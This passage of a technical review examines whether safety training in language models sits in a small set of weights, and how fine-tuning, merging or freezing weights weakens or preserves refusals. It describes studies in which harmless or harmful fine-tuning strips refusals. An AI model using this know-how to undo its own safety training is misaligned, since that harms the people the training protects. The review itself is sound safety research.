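This comparison is a poor test of SFT against RL because the new method's training data came from the same source as the test, while Google trained its model with a different recipe and for many other goals. On a separate set of harmful instructions, Google's model did slightly better, with a harmfulness score of 1.02 compared with 1.08 for the new method (1 is the best possible score).

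The 0.24% also refers to trainable parameters rather than changed weights, so the update need not be sparse. The method's success doesn't tie safety behavior to one layer either, since using features from layer 5 alone gave 95.4% safe answers and using features from layer 20 alone gave 96.2%.

"Localized" can also describe the training signal. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) started from chat models that already had safety training and applied on-policy distillation from a teacher steered toward refusing. The student's loss covered only 50 tokens associated with refusals, but its gradient could still reach any weight in the network. With 100 harmful prompts, this lowered the average success rate of harmful requests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6% to 1.5% without reducing average general ability.

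### The case against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety shares its main directions with everything else a model learns. They examined five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They compared developers' base and aligned models, and also trained their own safety-trained versions by SFT on examples of safe answers. The results were the same when they repeated the work using only DPO for the safety training.

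Researchers took the strongest directions of each safety or alignment update. Later training on mathematics and on harmful answers put no larger share of its weight change into these directions than into random ones, but that share had a larger effect on both mathematics scores and harmfulness. When they trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data and filtered out the supposed safety directions, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. Any change along these directions seems to have a strong effect.

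Next they compared the updates with one another. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the main output directions of two updates, with $k_A$ and $k_B$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)}.$$

The overlap score is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random sets of 410 directions in a space of 4,096 would score about 0.1. If safety had a dedicated subspace, alignment training and harmful training should overlap strongly, because they affect the same behavior in opposite ways. Every pair overlapped more than chance, but harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. In the models the team had safety-trained with SFT, the safety update was closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one.

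This is strong evidence that the largest part of a safety update is not about safety alone. It doesn't quite contradict Wei and colleagues, who also found that the most important safety directions were vital for ordinary tasks. They found their small safety region only after excluding everything that safety shared with those tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the dominant directions without excluding the shared part, so they could have missed a weak component specific to safety.

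The comparison with harmful training also assumes that harmful training reverses the changes made by safety training. It might instead create a new route around them. Wei and colleagues suspect this because later fine-tuning weakened safety even when critical weights were frozen. The two updates could then have little in common, even if safety training had changed a very specific part of the network.

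Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlaps in the activations that harmful and harmless prompts produce. This is compatible with the separate clusters that Jain and colleagues observed, because two clusters can spread out in the same directions and still have different centers. So a model could reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without processing them in a separate subspace.

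### The missing overlap measurement

The central question is whether the weights that RL changed are the same weights that cause the safety behavior. None of the studies discussed so far measures both sets in the same model or reports update sparsity for an RL run devoted only to safety. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu trained models with safety-only RL, so counting the changed weights in runs like theirs would be an obvious first step.

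Each existing study covers only part of the comparison between safety-critical weights and the weights changed by RL training. Wei and colleagues identified critical weights in a finished model but didn't compare them with the changes made during its training. Zong and colleagues transplanted training changes, but from models with no reported RL training. The subspace study by Ponkshe and colleagues comes closest to testing for overlap, but it compares directions, and two updates can share a direction without changing the same weights.

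A basic version of the missing measurement is easy to define. Let $C$ be the set of weights that RL changed, $S$ the set that interventions identify as critical for safety, and $n$ the total number of weights. The enrichment is

$$E = \frac{|C \cap S| \,/\, |S|}{|C| \,/\, n}.$$

Suppose RL changed 25% of the weights in a model with 8 billion weights, and 3% of all weights, or 240 million, were critical. By chance, about 60 million of the critical weights would be among those changed. If the actual number were 120 million, $E$ would be 120/60 = 2.

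The raw figure could easily mislead, because weight size affects the two sets in opposite ways. BF16 rounding hides changes to large weights, while the importance scores that Wei and colleagues used tend to be higher for large weights. Take the earlier invented example in which small weights visibly change 60% of the time and large ones 13.4%, for an average of 36.7%. If 80% of the critical weights were large, the expected share of critical weights that changed would be

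$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 13.4\% \approx 22.7\%.$$

That gives an enrichment of only 0.62, so RL would seem to avoid the safety-critical weights even if it had no such tendency. A fair test would compare weights of similar size or use the 32-bit master copy. It should also repeat the search for critical weights, since Yu and colleagues found that separate searches can return quite different sets.

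Even a large enrichment would show only a correlation. To test causation, researchers could copy the changed weights in the critical set into the model from before safety training, then repeat the test with an equal number of size-matched changed weights from outside the set. If only the first transplant made the model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, that would be evidence of localization. The second transplant would probably work to some extent too, because random sets succeeded in the circuit experiment. Running the same test after SFT, with matched learning rates and refusal rates, would show whether RL localizes safety behavior more than SFT does.

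## Whether trained safety behavior survives later changes

Such transplants could show which weights a safety behavior depends on, but not how long the behavior would last. Removing the behavior can mean restoring the checkpoint from before safety training, deleting the behavior while keeping everything else the model learned in that stage, or losing it through later training, often by accident. Restoring the old checkpoint undoes any update, sparse or dense, so sparsity can matter only for selective deletion and later training.

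A sparse update leaves fewer weights to search for the safety behavior, but this makes selective deletion easier only if some of those weights serve that behavior and little else. The experiments on safety-critical weights make that doubtful. If safety behavior were concentrated, developers could also correct it with small edits, for instance when a model refuses too many harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT on written-out reasoning, and ORPO on three models, and found that the training method changed how the models computed refusals. No method spread refusals across many components while also preserving general ability and allowing small, targeted corrections.

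Sparsity could make a safety behavior more or less likely to survive later training. New training might miss the few weights the behavior depends on, or it might destroy the behavior by changing only those few. Suppose later training changes 30% of a model's weights, and their positions are independent of which weights safety training changed. It then alters about 30% of the weights that safety training had changed, whether those were 20% or 90% of the model's weights.

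The small number of changed weights therefore doesn't by itself make a safety update more or less likely to survive later training. Separate runs from the same model change the same weights more often than chance predicts, so later training probably alters a larger share of the safety-trained weights than random overlap would. But changing a weight again doesn't necessarily undo the earlier update, because the new change may be small or may push the weight further in the same direction.

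### Averaging two fine-tuned models

Model merging combines separately trained models without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. If two models started from the same weights $\theta^0$ and training added the updates $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the merged model is

$$\theta^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2).$$

Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-weight models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Every merging method they tried raised accuracy above the average of the two originals for SFT models, but lowered it below that average for RL models. They call this a "sparsity curse" and argue that separate RL runs find different, fragile shortcuts, since their updates are nearly at right angles in almost every layer.

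This is evidence that some RL-trained skills don't survive simple averaging, but sparsity may not be the reason. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work also found that merging harmed RL-trained agents whose updates were relatively dense. The SFT models also started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve.

Averaging also halves each update. If the two updates have nothing in common, the merged model keeps only half of what each run changed, and that alone could lower its accuracy. A simple control would be to halve one RL update without adding the other. If accuracy fell just as far, halving would be enough to explain the drop, without any interference between the updates.

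Two runs can learn the same thing even if their weight updates are nearly orthogonal. If each update combines a useful part, identical in both runs, with unrelated noise, and the useful part makes up 5% of the update's squared norm, the cosine similarity between the updates is only about 0.05. RL gradients are noisy enough to make this plausible.

Wu and colleagues designed a merging method that protects the weights that matter most to each task, and it did much better on the RL models. Their tests covered mathematics and programming, so it is unknown whether RL-trained refusals would survive merging. Merging also differs from later training, which starts from the safe model and can adapt to the weights already there.

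### Losing refusals to harmless training data

Further training can weaken safety even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen chat models extra safety training by supervised fine-tuning, until the models gave no unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. After 100 examples, the Llama models gave unsafe answers to 60% to 86% of the harmful requests, and the Qwen models to 68% to 72%.

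This training was more aggressive than the count of 100 examples suggests. The models went through the examples five times in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00005, which is ten times the median for published SFT checkpoints.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage as much greater for safety than for other abilities. This is clearly true of Qwen, but the damage to Llama was much less specific to safety. The Qwen version with 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 72% unsafe answers, while its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%. The corresponding Llama model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, losing about a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

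The form of the later training mattered too. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the two Llama models with extra safety training gave unsafe answers to 25% and 11% of the requests after training on 100 examples, and to 59% and 31% after 5,000. The durability of a safety behavior therefore can't be determined from its own weight update alone.

The choice of examples affected the loss of safety behavior but did not prevent it. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In every case, the Llama models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

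### How training could drift into sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on an unrelated task might move a model's weights in directions to which its safe answers are especially sensitive. Such movement should be rare if safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights. But under the paper's theory, training may begin at right angles to all of these directions and later turn toward them.

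A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how. Suppose its safety depends only on $a$, and any movement of $a$ away from zero causes damage of $a^2/2$. The new task has the loss $-b - ab$, and both weights start at zero. At first the task gives no reason to change $a$, so training increases only $b$. But as $b$ grows, increasing $a$ starts to lower the loss as well. After a short time $t$, $b$ is about $t$ and $a$ is about $t^2/2$, so the damage is

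$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety would seem stable for a while and then fail quickly, even though no sudden event caused the failure.

For a real model, let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and let $\nabla g$ describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. Early in training,

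$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions even though the second does. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling, and a defense that checks only the initial gradient would miss it.

The paper describes the resulting loss of safety as inevitable, but that is true only if the coupling exists, and measuring it in language models required too much computation. The fourth-power law also needs stronger assumptions than the theorem states. The error term can be as large as a multiple of $t^3$, which outweighs $t^4$ early in training. The law holds in the two-weight example because the damage there is exactly quadratic.

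Springer and colleagues' experiments test a simpler part of the theory. They fine-tuned two small chat models on seven data sets and measured how far each finished update extended into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly separated harmless data from data that made the models unsafe. With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harm. Because it measures only the finished update, it can't show whether training pointed toward the sensitive directions from the start or turned toward them later.

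Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity using gradients for refusal answers, and found that safety training lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers. This drop may be weak evidence that the refusals are stable, because these gradients shrink whenever a model becomes more certain of its refusals. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity rose elevenfold in one matrix of the last layer but kept falling in the middle layers. Lower certainty alone would not obviously produce that difference, so the last layers may have a special role.

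None of this depends on how many weights safety training changed. A sensitive direction can involve every weight in a matrix, and the theory applies identically whether a model learned safety from RL or SFT.

### Freezing the important weights

If a few weights held the safety behavior, freezing them during later training should preserve it. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, using a safety-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They froze the weights that seemed most relevant to safety, fine-tuned the rest on another task and measured how often four kinds of harmful prompt succeeded.

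| What stayed frozen | Average success of harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of coordinates in a new basis | 14.7% |

Freezing weights helped, but even freezing half of them didn't fully protect the model. Some of the benefit may not depend on choosing safety-relevant weights, since freezing any half of a model limits how much later training can change it. Freezing random sets of the same size for comparison would show how much the choice matters.

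The last row comes from the team's own method. Before fine-tuning, they rewrote each matrix in new coordinates based on the activations that safety examples produce. Each new coordinate combines many of the original weights. Freezing 10% of these coordinates worked better than freezing 50% of the individual weights, which suggests that safety is more compact in these coordinates than in the original weights. Counting changed weights could easily fail to reveal this structure.

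Changes elsewhere in the network can also alter the effect of frozen weights. A frozen layer receives different inputs once earlier layers change, and later layers may use its output differently. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the critical weights stay fixed.

### Signals that outlast the refusals

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still represent them differently from harmless ones. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful text from a model's internal activations. They then fine-tuned models until refusals had largely disappeared. The classifier still caught more than 99% of the harmful text in one test after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, and about 90% or more after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

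Guo and colleagues found something similar by converting each layer's activations into scores for possible next words. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. Ten safety examples then brought unsafe answers back to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples.

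This is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals without erasing the information behind them. It is weaker evidence that the earlier safety training survived, because a model can learn to recognize harmful text during pretraining. Showing that some of the safety training remained would require giving the same ten examples to a model that never had safety training and checking whether it learned more slowly than the fine-tuned model.

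Guo and colleagues also argue that the last layer controls whether the model refuses. Copying that layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. However, the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would have this effect wherever in the network the damage occurred.

### Weight edits that stay while the behavior changes

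The weights changed by safety training could also remain intact after the behavior disappears. The best evidence comes from the reverse case, where refusals returned after an edit had suppressed them. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models, either to suppress refusals or to shorten answers. They then trained the edited models further with either SFT or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, here PPO with a reward model). The table shows averages over the five models.

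| Behavior | Before the edit | After the edit | After later SFT | After later RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Refusals largely returned after SFT but hardly at all after RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training method, because the two runs used different data and settings, so the result does not establish that RL leaves earlier changes alone. About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, which directly taught the model to decline. The RLHF data also contained harmful prompts, but the model learned from scores on its own answers, and a model that almost never refuses produces very few refusals to reward.

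The weights are more informative than the comparison between SFT and RLHF. Later training reversed less than 1% of the edit, even in models whose refusals had returned, so those models must have regained the behavior mostly through other weight changes. Similarly, a safety update might remain almost intact while new changes elsewhere override it. The number of safety-related weights that survive later training would then be a poor measure of how well the safety behavior survives.

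### Does safety last longer when RL teaches it?

RL causes less forgetting of abilities the model already had, but the behaviors RL teaches could still be easy for later SFT to erase.

Several studies come close to a direct comparison. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models for safety with SFT or DPO and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. They also compared standard safety answers with more natural ones tailored to each request. The standard answers were stock refusals for SFT and came from an existing set of preference pairs for DPO. The table shows the share of the Mistral models' answers that were harmful.

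| Safety training | After safety training | After later SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| SFT, natural answers | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| DPO, existing preference pairs | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| DPO, natural answers | 0.2% | 71.3% |

DPO made the models much safer at first, but most of that advantage disappeared after later training. The comparison with SFT isn't fair, because the SFT runs started from a pretrained model, the DPO runs started from one that could already follow instructions, and the safety data differed. A result for DPO is also weak evidence about PPO or GRPO.

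Natural answers seemed to last somewhat better under both methods, and they were usually closer to what the original model would have written. RL also starts from the model's own answers, which is some reason to expect RL-trained safety to last. But RL doesn't guarantee varied answers. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", and they cite earlier evidence that reward-based training can also settle on such stock refusals.

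A better-matched comparison uses distillation instead of RL. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did four training runs, each starting from the same 1.7-billion-weight student. All four included ordinary SFT on instruction and safety data. In three of them, a teacher model also supplied next-token probabilities for either the student's own answers or the teacher's. They then trained every student for one pass on GSM8K. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests.

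| Safety training | Before math training | After math training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without a teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student's answers, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's answers, teacher with safety in pretraining | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student's answers, teacher with safety in pretraining | 0.2% | 5.2% |

With the same teacher and nearly equal safety at the start, training on the student's own answers led to about a third as much harmful compliance after the math training. This is good evidence that the way a model learns safety can affect how long it lasts. But training on the student's own answers wasn't enough by itself, since the run whose teacher had only ordinary safety training ended up slightly worse than SFT. The two kinds of distillation also used different loss functions, which measured KL divergence in opposite directions.

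When Shang and colleagues replaced a fifth or more of the math data with harmful examples, the best student did no better than the SFT model.

The teacher's importance fits other evidence that it matters when a model learns about safety. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety judgments throughout the pretraining text, and the resulting models lost less safety in later fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two models trained on different data late in pretraining. After SFT, they refused almost the same share of harmful requests (89.5% and 88.2%), but GRPO training on the Countdown arithmetic game then reduced refusals far less in the model whose late pretraining had included safety data. Models that look equally safe can therefore differ in how durable their safety is, even before any RL safety training.

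Models with similar refusal rates can also differ in how much their log-odds of refusing must fall before they usually comply. Suppose one model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are 5 and another's are 10. They refuse 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, so a test with 100 prompts would hardly distinguish them. If later training lowers both log-odds by 6, the first model refuses only 27% of the time, while the second still refuses 98%.

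*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses RL for the safety training, then tests the models after SFT on ordinary instructions or mathematics, and after RL on general preference data. But its main controlled comparison is with standard GRPO on the same starting model and safety data, so it compares two forms of RL rather than RL with SFT.

### The experiment that is missing

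None of these studies compares RL and SFT as ways to teach the same safety behavior, starting from the same model and reaching the same initial safety, before putting both models through the same later training. Such a test would be affordable with models of a few billion weights. It would need at least three kinds of safety training on the same prompts:

- RL with a reward for safe and useful answers
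- SFT on safe answers from another model
- SFT on the model's own safe answers, which it generates afresh during training

The last run would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the model's own answers. Researchers should match the models on both how often they refuse and the probability they assign to refusals, and check that they answer harmless requests equally well. Each model would then get the same later training, once with SFT and once with RL, repeated for several training lengths and random seeds.

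Even if safety taught by RL clearly proved more durable, that wouldn't show that sparsity was the reason. To test that, researchers could teach safety by RL twice, once with plain gradient descent and once with AdamW, because the two optimizers produce updates that differ greatly in sparsity. If the two models began with equal refusal margins and lost safety at the same rate, the number of changed weights would probably have little effect on durability. If the sparser model lost safety faster, that would be the first direct evidence that sparse updates make safety training fragile.
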